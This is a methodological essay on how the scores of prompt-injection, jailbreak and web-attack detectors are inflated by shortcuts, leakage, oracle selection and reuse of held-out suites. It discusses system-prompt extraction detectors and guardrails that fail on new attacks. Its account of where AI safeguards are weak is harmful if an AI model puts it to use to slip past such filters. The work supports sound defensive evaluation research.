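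A dataset shortcut is an obvious possible explanation. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a detector can label their prompts correctly by recognising the source, without looking for an attack. Fomin trained a separate classifier to guess the source of a prompt, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 original datasets. This classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. With the raw internal state as input, it was right 89.1% of the time.

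This establishes that the clues exist, but not that the attack detector uses them. To find out, Fomin measured how much the detector's weight on each feature depended on any one dataset. If wⱼ is the weight on feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without dataset i, then

retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A feature with retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin labelled features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. For Llama, the share labelled as shortcuts rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

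When Fomin removed the 14 features, however, the AUC changed by only 0.1 point, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The gap also remains on datasets that contain both classes, where the label is less easily inferred from the source. On five of these datasets, withholding still lowered performance by 12.5 points on average.

Fomin tried seven fixes, none of which closed the gap. Three gave small datasets or under-represented attack categories more weight in training, which lowered accuracy on withheld datasets by 0.5 to 1 point. Balancing the two classes changed nothing. Training the detector so that a second classifier could not identify the source gained 0.4 points, but the effect varied from run to run. Deleting the shortcut features gained 0.7 points on Gemma.

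The most informative failed repair removed the 16 directions in the model's internal state that best identify a prompt's source. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02 points. Individual datasets changed much more, with one email-injection dataset gaining 21.4 points and InjecAgent losing 34.4. Fomin takes this as a sign that the information identifying a prompt's source partly overlaps with the information identifying an attack, so deleting one damages the other. The tuning was not exhaustive, and a better version of one of these repairs might work.

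Withholding whole categories instead of single datasets lowered accuracy by another 2.6 points. Nearly all of the extra loss among attacks came from harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% once both AdvBench and HarmBench were withheld from training. The two datasets are close together in the model's internal representation, so training on one had helped the detector recognise the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the loss was a point or less. Accuracy on one injection dataset rose 9.9 points when the rest of its category was also withheld.

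A dataset boundary can be nearly as strict as a category boundary or much too lenient, depending on whether a closely related dataset stays in the training data. Fomin lists this as a limitation, because the test understates the gap a deployed detector would face if the datasets share a methodology. Fomin checked for one form of overlap, exact copies, and found that 10.5% of the prompts had them in other datasets. All of these prompts were harmless, so no attack leaked into training this way, and removing the copies would, if anything, widen the gap.

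Fomin lists other limits. Datasets that don't resemble real traffic can make the score too high or too low. The test doesn't measure how well the detector works against an attacker who studies it and designs prompts to get past it. The detector needs access to a language model's internals, which many companies don't have for the models they buy.

### A near-perfect score

At the other extreme, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (October 2026) reports an average recall of 99.98% on withheld families for its detector, AdvGuard. AdvGuard is meant to stop people from extracting a language model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it.

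AdvGuard scores each prompt on its own and then analyzes the whole session. It links each new prompt to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, so rewordings of the same request form a cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually large clusters, and a small neural network decides whether each is an attack. The network receives only the strength of the links and how they connect.

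This design could generalise because any attack tool that tries many versions of one request leaves the same pattern. The network also never receives a tool's vocabulary, so it can't memorise it. The four families are four published attacks, so they differ in source and, to some extent, in mechanism. One generates paraphrases, one optimises its prompts, one uses an AI agent and one mutates existing prompts. But all four produce many attempts at much the same thing.

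Other explanations would produce the same score, and the paper's results don't rule them out:

| Possible explanation | What the paper reports | Check that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| All four families leave one shared trace | The design looks for such a trace | Withhold attacks that succeed in one prompt, or whose prompts have little in common |
| The detector recognises the harmless sources | Separate harmless prompts for training and testing, with no mention of withholding a harmless source | Withhold a harmless dataset along with each attack family |
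| A stage that never trained on attacks does the work | In a separate test, the statistical filter already caught practically every attack | Report recall and false alarms for each stage on each withheld family |
| The settings suit all four families | Comparisons of several thresholds and cluster sizes, with no mention of repeating them in each fold | Choose the settings again in each fold, without the withheld family |
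| The harmless test items were easy | No false alarms here, but about 3% on real chat logs elsewhere in the paper | Repeat the folds with the chat logs as the harmless items |

None of these is a demonstrated flaw. For instance, if the statistical filter accounts for the recall, the detector may be very good, and withholding families tested a part of it that mattered little. The paper also has some evidence that a crude measure, such as the size of a cluster, would not be enough. A network that received only summary numbers, without the pattern of links, averaged 40% accuracy on four other attack collections, while the full network reached 100%.

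The first check in the table is the most important because it covers possible weaknesses that the paper acknowledges. Very short sessions may escape detection, and the detector may be less sensitive to heavily disguised or stylistically varied prompts. Testing on a withheld family of such attacks would show how far the result extends.

The paper includes one test with a wider boundary, in which the attackers had other goals. AdvGuard caught 93.7% of jailbreak prompts and 94.3% of prompt injections, but it flagged 10.1% and 4.4% of the harmless prompts, respectively. Those tests had a different set-up from the four folds, so the change in goal may not account for all of the difference in results. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct at a false-positive rate of 10.1%.

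## Everything the withheld family must be kept from

Removing an attack family from the training data is easy, but the family must also be kept out of the scores developers use to decide when to stop training and how high to set the alarm threshold. Otherwise, it still influences the detector.

Write λ for everything the developers choose, and rₖ(λ) for the score on the withheld family Fₖ of a detector built with those choices. In a clean fold they pick λ̂ using only data without Fₖ, and report rₖ(λ̂). In a leaky fold they try many values of λ and report the best result on Fₖ. Since λ̂ is one of the values they could have tried,

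max over λ of rₖ(λ) ≥ rₖ(λ̂).

On the same test examples, the leak can therefore only raise the score. The size of the increase depends on how many values the developers try and how differently those values perform on Fₖ.

### Copies, stopping, thresholds and calibration

The crudest leak is a copy. Public attack collections borrow from one another, so a prompt in the withheld family may also sit in a training family, perhaps with a comma changed. Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies need a rule for similarity. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, a preprint on the prompt-attack detector they developed, cut each prompt into overlapping pieces of five characters and compare the sets:

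similarity of A and B = (pieces found in both) / (pieces found in either).

They group prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more and put each group entirely in one fold. They also run the test without the grouping and use the difference in scores to estimate how much the copies helped. Their folds are random. In a leave-one-threat-out test, the evaluators would also have to delete any training prompt that shares a group with a prompt from the withheld family.

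Early stopping is a less visible source of leakage. Training runs in many small rounds, and developers usually stop when the score on some monitoring data no longer improves. If that data includes the withheld family, they pick the round where the detector happened to do best on that family, out of possibly hundreds. Goehausen and Sousa allow up to 800 rounds and stop after 40 without improvement, but they monitor 15% of the training data, set aside for this purpose.

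Goehausen and Sousa use the same slice to choose the alarm threshold in each fold. The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which leaves a team plenty of room to pick a flattering one. When they compared their detector with rival products, they reset the threshold on the prompts they then scored, and they acknowledge that this slightly overstates their results. They also describe their headline threshold in two ways, as chosen on the inner slices and as chosen on the held-out folds. Only the first would keep the test data out of the choice, although luck can't improve the results much when a single threshold covers some 12,000 prompts.

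The cleanest solution is to set the threshold on harmless prompts alone, as Biswas did. Nothing from the withheld family's test then influences the threshold, provided the test uses different harmless prompts. Setting a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms requires attacks, which must come from the other families.

Calibration turns a detector's raw score into a probability. Developers fit a curve to examples with known labels, so that about 30% of the inputs with a calibrated score of 0.3 are attacks. If those examples include the withheld family, the curve reflects how that family's attacks score, which nobody would know for a new attack. Developers should therefore fit the curve on harmless data and the other attack families.

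### Choosing settings with a second withheld family

Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the network size and the strength of the attacks in adversarial training, are the hardest choices to keep independent of the withheld family. Developers usually choose them by testing on fresh examples from the training families, but that measures how well each setting handles the kinds of attack the detector was trained on. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), a study of image classifiers, reports that models with high accuracy on this kind of validation data often did badly on the withheld data. This gives developers a reason to choose hyperparameters by their scores on the withheld family, a practice called oracle selection.

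Nested selection lets developers choose a detector's settings without using the withheld family. Suppose there are five families, A to E, and the fold withholds E. The developers also withhold D, to stand in for an unknown attack during tuning. They build a detector from A, B and C with each candidate setting and keep the setting that does best on D. They then use that setting to build a final detector from A, B, C and D, and test it on E.

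A choice that rests on D alone may suit only D. The fuller version rotates the second family as well, so that each setting gets a score on A, B, C and D in turn, and the developers keep the setting with the best average. With K families and S candidate settings, this takes

K × (S × (K − 1) + 1)

rounds of training. Five families and twenty settings make 405 rounds. Withholding only one tuning family per fold takes 105, and oracle selection takes 100. The price is small for a detector that trains in seconds and prohibitive for a large model under adversarial training.

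Nested selection keeps the choice of setting from inflating the score on E, but the chosen setting may still be poor. The inner detectors train on three families and the final detector on four, so the best setting may differ between them. The setting is also chosen using an average of only four scores, and scores on different families can be tens of points apart.

### What happened when every method chose in the same way

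Researchers who build models for new environments ran into this problem before most security researchers did. In their field the withheld unit is a domain. For example, a classifier might learn from photos, paintings and cartoons, and then have to recognise the same objects in sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reviewed more than thirty methods for this and noticed that some researchers had not reported how they chose their settings, and so might have used the test domain to choose them.

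Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods under three explicit selection rules on seven image datasets. One of the nine was plain training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. They tried 20 random settings of each method for each withheld domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

| Rule for choosing settings | Where the choice is made | Plain training, average accuracy (%) | Best of the eight other methods (%) |
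|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Fresh examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training domain withheld in turn, as in nested selection | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Oracle | Examples from the test domain itself | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Under every rule, no method beat plain training by more than a point on average. Plain training also beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give a comparison. Equal selection doesn't fully explain this, because they also used a larger network than most earlier work and varied the training images more heavily. They say their result does not refute the earlier papers, since those methods might improve with the same techniques. But when they gave the eight rival methods the same network and the same care, the methods did not regain their advantage over plain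 training.

The table also shows how an unequal comparison can produce a gain. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the eight, tries to learn features for which the same final layer is best in every training domain. It averaged 69.2% with oracle selection, while plain training averaged 67.0% with ordinary validation, an apparent gain of 2.2 points. When both methods use the same selection rule, invariant risk minimisation is 1.0 point behind, 0.9 behind or 0.3 ahead, depending on the rule.

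The effect is very large on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. The unequal comparison gives invariant risk minimisation a lead of 18 points (70.2% against 52.0%). With oracle selection for both methods, the lead is still almost 12 points, so some of its settings do work much better. With ordinary validation the lead disappears, because neither the developers nor anyone deploying the method could recognise those settings without the test domain.

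Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark, though they allow it for methods that don't yet have a selection rule, if the researchers disclose it and limit their access to the test domain. They allowed themselves one look at the test domain for each of 20 settings, after a fixed number of training steps. This ruled out early stopping, which would have added many more looks. Even with this limit, oracle selection raised the score of plain training by 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on a set of photos from different camera locations. On the other five datasets, the change was between −0.4 and +1.4. It can be negative because they chose settings on one part of the test domain and scored them on another.

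Nested selection did worse than ordinary validation in this study. The gap for plain training was 3.2 points, but about four-fifths of it came from Colored MNIST, and the average gap on the other six datasets was under a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude that ordinary validation is the right way to tune. They note that leave-one-domain-out selection assumes the training and test domains come from a common source of domains. Attack families may not meet that assumption, so nested selection could choose badly for them too.

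Another way to limit oracle selection is to make one choice serve several tests. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy oracle selection added on four groups of three domains. The gain was 0.07 to 1.26 points when each domain could have its own model, and 35 to 79% smaller when one model had to serve all three. For a similar reason, an evaluator of attack detectors could require the same settings in every fold. Yu and colleagues add that a team that follows the selection rules can still leak test information if it used test results to narrow the range of candidate settings beforehand.

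### A small lead that depended on one setting

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, describe a detector for jailbreaks in which a program has optimised the text at the end of the prompt. The detector follows how uncertain the language model is about each next word. It keeps a running total,

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k),

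where Zₜ is the uncertainty at word t compared with its normal level, and it raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. The slack k decides how much extra uncertainty the detector ignores, and its standard value is 0. Strictly, the model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The rival method splits the prompt into windows and flags the prompt if any window is too improbable. Its main setting is the window length, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried five values. They ran a rotating test over three, four and then five attack families, and in each fold they set both detectors' thresholds without using the withheld family. The table gives the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), averaged over the folds and six language models.

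| Families in the rotation | New detector, k = −0.5 | New detector, k = 0 | Rival, best window in each fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Two choices here depended on the withheld families, one favouring the rival and the other the new detector. The rival used whichever window did best on each withheld family. The new detector's main rotating result uses k = −0.5, which had given it the best F1 on all six models in an earlier test on the same pool of attacks. At k = −0.5 the new detector leads by 0.02 or 0.03, and at the standard setting it is level or slightly behind.

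Alshaalan and Rodrigues report all of this, and they use k = 0 for their main results outside the rotation. The scores also vary between folds by around 0.1 to 0.15, several times the size of either lead. A clean comparison would choose both k and the window in each fold from the remaining families. That would probably lower the rival's scores, and the new detector might then come out ahead, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

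### Seven families of web attack

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, prevented most of these leaks in one study and measured what was left. They tested the first stage of a two-stage system for protecting websites. In this stage, a fast model reads every request and either closes it as harmless or passes it on to a slower, more careful stage. Nobody examines an attack that the fast model closes, so their main measure is the share of attacks it passes on when it may pass on only 5% of harmless requests.

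The harmless requests came from a public recording of people using 692 real websites. The attacks came from a public collection with seven families, including cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page), path traversal (asking for files outside the folder the site is meant to serve) and attacks on two well-known vulnerabilities, Log4Shell and Shellshock. In each fold, one family appeared only in the test. The researchers used the others for training and for fitting the calibration curve, and set the 5% threshold on harmless requests alone. They split the attacks by text so that the same attack string could not appear in both training and test, and they fixed their main comparisons in a written plan before the first run.

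Kisielewicz and colleagues first had to repair the data. The public collection sends every attack in the same request, to the same address and with the same parameter name. They trained a control classifier on only the address, method, content type and parameter names of each request, without the value that carries the attack, and its AUC was 1.000. Because all seven families shared this shortcut, withholding one would not have exposed it, and a detector could have scored perfectly on every fold without learning anything about attacks. The researchers then moved each attack string into a real recorded request, where it replaced the value of one parameter. The control's AUC fell to 0.496, about chance.

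The researchers also found a fainter shared trace in how the collection encodes special characters. An escaped parenthesis appears in 67 to 100% of the attacks in four families and in 0.2% of harmless requests. This trace strongly affected the simplest detector, which weighs short sequences of characters. When cross-site scripting was withheld, the detector flagged 88% of those attacks, but only 15% after the researchers decoded all the requests and retrained it. The results for ModernBERT, a medium-sized language model trained on the known families, barely changed.

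| Withheld family | Test attacks | ModernBERT (%) | Character sequences (%) | Hand-written rules (%) | Jev (%) | Clef (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2,839 | 98 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Path traversal | 2,858 | 56 | 3 | 86 | 99 | 98 |
| Command execution | 1,162 | 98 | 86 | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| SQL injection | 427 | 94 | 68 | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| Log4Shell | 104 | 82 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
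| XML external entities | 35 | 100 | 94 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Shellshock | 23 | 100 | 91 | 87 | 100 | 100 |

The hand-written rules are the OWASP Core Rule Set, an open collection for web firewalls. Jev and Clef are commercial models from TypeSafe and Cloudflare that answer a yes-or-no question about a request with a probability.

ModernBERT averaged 90% over the seven families but scored only 55.4% on path traversal when that family was withheld from training. It scored 99.8% on the same requests when traversal was among the training families, so these attacks are not hard in themselves.

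The calibrated probabilities were worse than the threshold results. ModernBERT gave 56% of the withheld traversal attacks less than a 5% chance of being attacks. The calibration curve was fitted to families that ModernBERT was trained on, whose attacks nearly always got high scores, so it assigned middling scores a low probability of attack. Two other kinds of curve had the same problem. The researchers also tried a rule with a statistical guarantee that it closes at most 5% of attacks without review, on average, if they resemble the attacks used to set it. With ModernBERT, it closed 65% of the withheld traversal attacks. At a site that receives ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them unfamiliar traversal attacks, the rule would close about 6,500 of those attacks a day.

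### The same training, ten times

Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times on the traversal fold with the same data and settings. The runs differed only in the random seed or in tiny variations in the graphics card's arithmetic. The share of withheld traversal attacks that ModernBERT passed on ranged from 50% to 81%. Three runs with the same seed gave 53%, 55% and 81%. For Log4Shell, the share ranged from 60% to 96% across seven runs.

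On the known families, every traversal run passed on between 98.4 and 99.4% of attacks, so ordinary validation could not have shown which run would cope best with traversal. A team that trained ten detectors and published the one that did best on the withheld family would report 81%, although the ten average 62%. No withheld attacks would have leaked into the training data. The 19-point difference would come entirely from oracle selection, which here means choosing among random seeds by their scores on the withheld family. Kisielewicz and colleagues happened to keep the 81% run for some of their later tests, and they point out that this favours ModernBERT.

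The study still has some smaller leaks. Differently encoded versions of one attack string can appear in both the training and test sets, which inflates the scores on known families and makes their gap with withheld families look larger. Also, 68% of the harmless test requests share their site, method and path with a training request.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on the data. On a set of web requests from 2007, ModernBERT caught at least 83% of every withheld family, while Jev caught only 10% of one family. In four of the six families, most attacks contain a run of encoded spaces that harmless requests almost never have, so training on some families helped with the others. Jev rated 92% of the set's artificial harmless requests as probable attacks, which left its threshold too high to catch much.

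### Models that may already have learned the attack

Rotation cannot test Jev and Clef, the finished commercial models whose near-perfect scores on the main data look like the strongest result in the study. Their threshold depends only on harmless requests and calibration leaves the order of their scores unchanged, so their decisions are the same whichever family the researchers withhold. A family could be unseen for Jev only if it was absent from Jev's original training data. TypeSafe does not disclose what that data contains, and the attack lists have been public for years, so it may include them.

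Image researchers can partly measure how much pretraining contributes. Yu and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photos and adapted it to the training domains, either by adjusting only its last layer or by adjusting all of it. Adjusting all of it draws more on the training domains, so it should score higher if those domains are what teaches the network to handle the withheld one. On pictures of everyday objects, adjusting only the last layer scored higher, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On sketches, which look little like ImageNet photos, it scored 31 points lower. The result on the object pictures therefore owed more to ImageNet than to the training domains.

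Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from a network pretrained on unlabeled images. With one such network, fine-tuning all the weights again scored higher, 57.3% to 43.4%. This evidence is indirect because it shows where the useful knowledge came from but doesn't identify any particular test image in the pretraining data.

Neither remedy is practical for language models. Training a large one from scratch without a given attack family would cost far too much, and learning without labels doesn't keep the family out, since a model can learn an attack from a description in ordinary text. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried an older model, T0, which predates Log4Shell, but it failed the check they had set beforehand. It rated two familiar kinds of attack as less suspicious than harmless requests, so its result on Log4Shell would have meant nothing.

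Written rules allow a better test, because anyone can read them and see their date. The June 2021 release of the OWASP rules came out six months before Log4Shell was disclosed, so the attack was unseen when the rules were written. That release blocked every Log4Shell attack that arrived in a parameter, thanks to a rule written for a different attack, but only 2% of those that arrived in a request header.

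For Jev and Clef, the closest substitute is an attack published after the model's release. Kisielewicz and colleagues converted public exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026 into requests. Jev handled 98% of the exploits correctly and Clef 97%. In a later collection, only nine exploits were for vulnerabilities published after Jev's release. Jev handled all nine correctly, but with so few cases its true rate could be as low as 66%. Clef handled four of the five published after its release correctly. All of these exploits belong to known classes of attack, so the results show that the models can handle new examples of familiar kinds. An attack can also become known before it is published.

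Even those high rates are partly an artefact, because the exploits come from a vulnerability scanner, whose requests look different from ordinary browsing even without an attack in them. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the scanner's request style, the researchers made "benign twins" of 62 exploit requests by replacing the attack with a legitimate value, such as a search term, and leaving everything else unchanged. A detector that reacts to the attack should escalate the exploit and dismiss the twin.

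| Detector | Exploit requests passed on (%) | Benign twins passed on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100 | 37 |
| Clef | 98 | 27 |
| Hand-written rules | 74 | 2 |
| ModernBERT, trained on six families in each fold | 67 | 1 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all seven families and older exploits | 100 | 89 |
| Control that never sees parameter values, with older exploits | 100 | 100 |

Jev gave every exploit a higher score than its twin, so it does recognise the attacks. But its threshold came from ordinary browsing, and many harmless scanner requests scored above it because of their shape alone. ModernBERT passed on 99% of the recent exploits after training on exploits from 2015 to 2024, but this apparent improvement came mostly from learning to recognise the scanner. The control, which can't see the attack, passed on 93% of the recent exploits after the same training. The twins show this too, because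 ModernBERT passed on only 2% of them after training on the seven families alone.

An operator who uses Jev benefits from whatever Jev learned before release. If that included path traversal, the site is better protected against path traversal, and it would be odd to call this cheating. But it is a mistake to use the 99% to predict how well Jev will handle an attack that nobody has published yet, because Jev can't have learned about that attack in advance.

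Vendors can also change their models without notice. During the study, TypeSafe moved the general name "Jev" to a new version, which changed some of the answers, and Cloudflare gives no version number for Clef. Kisielewicz and colleagues therefore limit their claim to attack families absent from all the data used to fit the operator's own system, and warn that their results may overstate how well these models would handle a class of attack that no pretraining data contains.

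## How repeated use turns a held-out suite into a tuning target

A team can keep an attack family out of its training data, thresholds and settings and still report an inflated score, because other teams may have used the same family before. Suppose a research group publishes a suite of six attack families, and fifty teams report results on it over the next year. A new team that has never run the suite then reads which families break most defences and which techniques raised the scores. It builds a defence from those techniques and tests it once. The study breaks no rule, but earlier results on the suite influenced the design of the defence.

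In reuse contamination, a held-out suite loses its validity because earlier results on it have shaped the defences now tested on it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that analysts can easily overfit to a held-out set if they consult it repeatedly and let each result guide the next step. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), once information from a test set has reached the modeller, "it can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense".

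Training on the test attacks is a cruder fault than reuse contamination, because the defence fits the attacks themselves. Reuse contamination can occur even when the training data contains nothing from the suite. Like reuse contamination, oracle selection works through scores, but a single team causes it and can undo it by rerunning its study with a clean selection rule. No team can undo reuse contamination alone, because the information has spread through the literature.

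A weak attack also produces scores that are too good. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on one language model. Averaged over the defences, the most successful static attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 chosen for vulnerability. A weak attack inflates the score of even the first defence tested, whereas contamination from reuse builds up over time, so a suite can give an accurate score for the first defence and an inflated one for the fiftieth.

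### How the information travels

The simplest way for a held-out suite to become a tuning target is for defence designers to read about it. Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer", but their paper explains how each attack works, shows example pictures and links to the code. A designer who has read that fog, snow and Gabor noise all cover parts of a picture can train on some other pattern that does the same. This follows the researchers' request not to train on the suite itself, but it still prepares the defence for half of the suite.

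Teams also keep whichever variant scores best. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) give examples from widely used code in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. The official example for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, measures accuracy on the ImageNet validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version of the model. Researchers usually report results on those same images, because the organisers withhold the official test labels.

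Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. To see how much extra submissions help, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the copies were identical, so the difference in their scores was due to chance.

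Poor results often go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of standard papers reported positive results, against 44% in a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. In research on solving the equations of fluid flow, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) found that 220 of the 232 abstracts that mentioned results gave only positive ones, and none gave only negative ones. Neither field studies attacks, but a team whose defence fails on a well-known suite has much the same reason not to publish, so readers mainly see the defences that suit it.

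Later teams copy designs and code from published models that scored well, and Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that this also passes on some information about the test set. To put an upper limit on how much a model can have inherited, they imagine a referee who knew everything about machine learning on the day the test set was created and has slept ever since. The shorter the instructions this referee would need to rebuild the model, the less the test set can have influenced it. For ImageNet, the instructions could mention momentum by name, because that training technique is older than the test images, but they would have to explain batch normalisation, a newer technique that may have become popular because it did well on such test sets.

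For ResNet-152, an image network, Arora and Zhang needed 426 bits of instructions. With 50,000 test images and a measured error of 4.49%, their formula then gives an upper limit of 7.39% on the true error, with 95% confidence. If six attack families replace the 50,000 images, the limit rises to about 99%, which is too high to be useful.

Published attacks also end up in training data. *SoK* (2025) merged 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources into one public dataset. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) drew harmful requests from 13 public sources, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which other researchers use as tests. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that the pretraining data of modern detectors, including their own, contains public prompt-injection datasets. Reuse can therefore lead to detectors being trained on the test attacks, even if nobody decided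 to do so.

It is hard to prove from scores that a detector has been tuned to a test suite. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector scored a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 items from JailbreakBench, and treats the gap as evidence of memorisation. But JailbreakBench's attacks are plainly harmful requests, and ProtectAI's detector also caught none of the harmful requests in Fomin's study, so it may not be built to detect them.

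Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects contamination but says the result can't prove it, since the new prompts also differ in style. Most hide their purpose behind a professional pretext, such as a security audit.

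None of these routes requires bad faith. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019) cites the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who argue that p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives the desired result, need not be intentional. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) adds their point that choices that depend on the data can invalidate a result even if the analyst runs only one test, because the analyst chose that test after seeing the data. This point applies to the December newcomer.

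Tuning to a held-out suite doesn't require its test labels, which are already known in a suite of jailbreaks because every item is an attack. A published table of average scores is enough to guide the next design. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as a closed feedback loop, in which the designer of the k-th model can use at least k − 1 bits of information about how earlier models performed.

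### Twenty equally good variants

In the earlier example of twenty equally good prompt filters, the scores differed only through sampling luck. A second invented example adds a larger source of variation, the attack families. A team has twenty variants of a defence with the same true robustness, meaning the same average over all the families that attackers might use. On any single family, each variant scores above or below its average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 12 points. One variant happens to cope well with fog and another with snow. With 1,000 attacks per family, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points if half the attacks succeed. The suite has six families, and the team publishes the variant with the highest average across them.

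The expected selection bias is

bias = m(V) × √((σ² + s²) / F),

where V is the number of variants, σ the standard deviation between families, s the sampling noise and F the number of families. The factor m(V) is the expected highest value among V independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 draws. So

bias = 1.87 × √((144 + 2.5) / 6) ≈ 9.2 points.

If every variant really withstands half of all attacks, the team will report about 59%.

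| Variants tried | 6 families, 1,000 attacks each | 6 families, 10,000 attacks each | 24 families, 1,000 attacks each | No differences between families, 6,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 1.6 |

With twenty variants, collecting ten times as many attacks reduces the bias by less than 0.1 point, while collecting four times as many families halves it. Getting the bias below one point would take more than 500 families.

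The last column shows ordinary test-set reuse, where sampling noise is the only thing to select on. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of formula for leaderboards, with the number of tasks in place of the number of families. They estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is about 0.9 points too high. Adding tasks reduces this bias because each task is a new draw, but adding more fog pictures doesn't reduce the bias from selecting a variant that copes well with fog, since that variant will cope well with the new pictures too.

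For the same reason, an ordinary replication would not catch the problem. The chosen variant is better on these six families, so if another team tested it on new attacks from the same families, only about 0.2 of the 9.2 points would disappear. The other nine would disappear only in a test on new families.

The 12 points are a guess, but they have some support. The spread of Kisielewicz and colleagues' repeated ModernBERT runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points on path traversal and 13 on Log4Shell. But the same detector scored close to 100% on several other families, where variants have little room to differ, so 12 points on every family would be too high for this detector. With 4 points, the bias falls to 3.3.

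The example also assumes that all variants are equally robust. If true robustness varied between variants with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer of twenty would score about 13.1 points above the average variant, with 6.6 points coming from real improvement and 6.5 from luck.

Variants are rarely independent, since a team usually changes a few settings of one design. When variants have similar strengths and weaknesses, selecting the best one biases its score less, an effect that *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) examines for ordinary test sets. In the example, a correlation of 0.75 between the variants would halve the bias.

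The normal distribution is another simplifying assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. Selecting on the measure does little harm if the errors are normally distributed. If large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the highest-scoring candidates can be worse than those just below them. Errors are bounded when scores run from 0 to 100%, but a rare variant that exploits some peculiarity of the suite would have a similar effect. The 100% ceiling limits how much scores can be inflated, because a filter that already catches 95% of attacks can't score much above its true rate.

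All this describes a single round of selection. Suppose a second team tries twenty changes to the winner, and each shifts the score on each of six families by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 6 points. Picking the change with the best average then adds about 4.6 points to that average by chance. Arora and Zhang give general rates for testing t models on N examples. If designers never see the test results, the largest error grows like √(log t / N). If they see each score before designing the next model, it can grow like √(t / N), and the test may be worthless once t exceeds N. That worst case assumes designers who fully exploit every score, and it rarely worries researchers with 50,000 test images. But if each family counts as one example, t exceeds N at the seventh variant tested on a six-family suite.

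### Knowing the threat is enough

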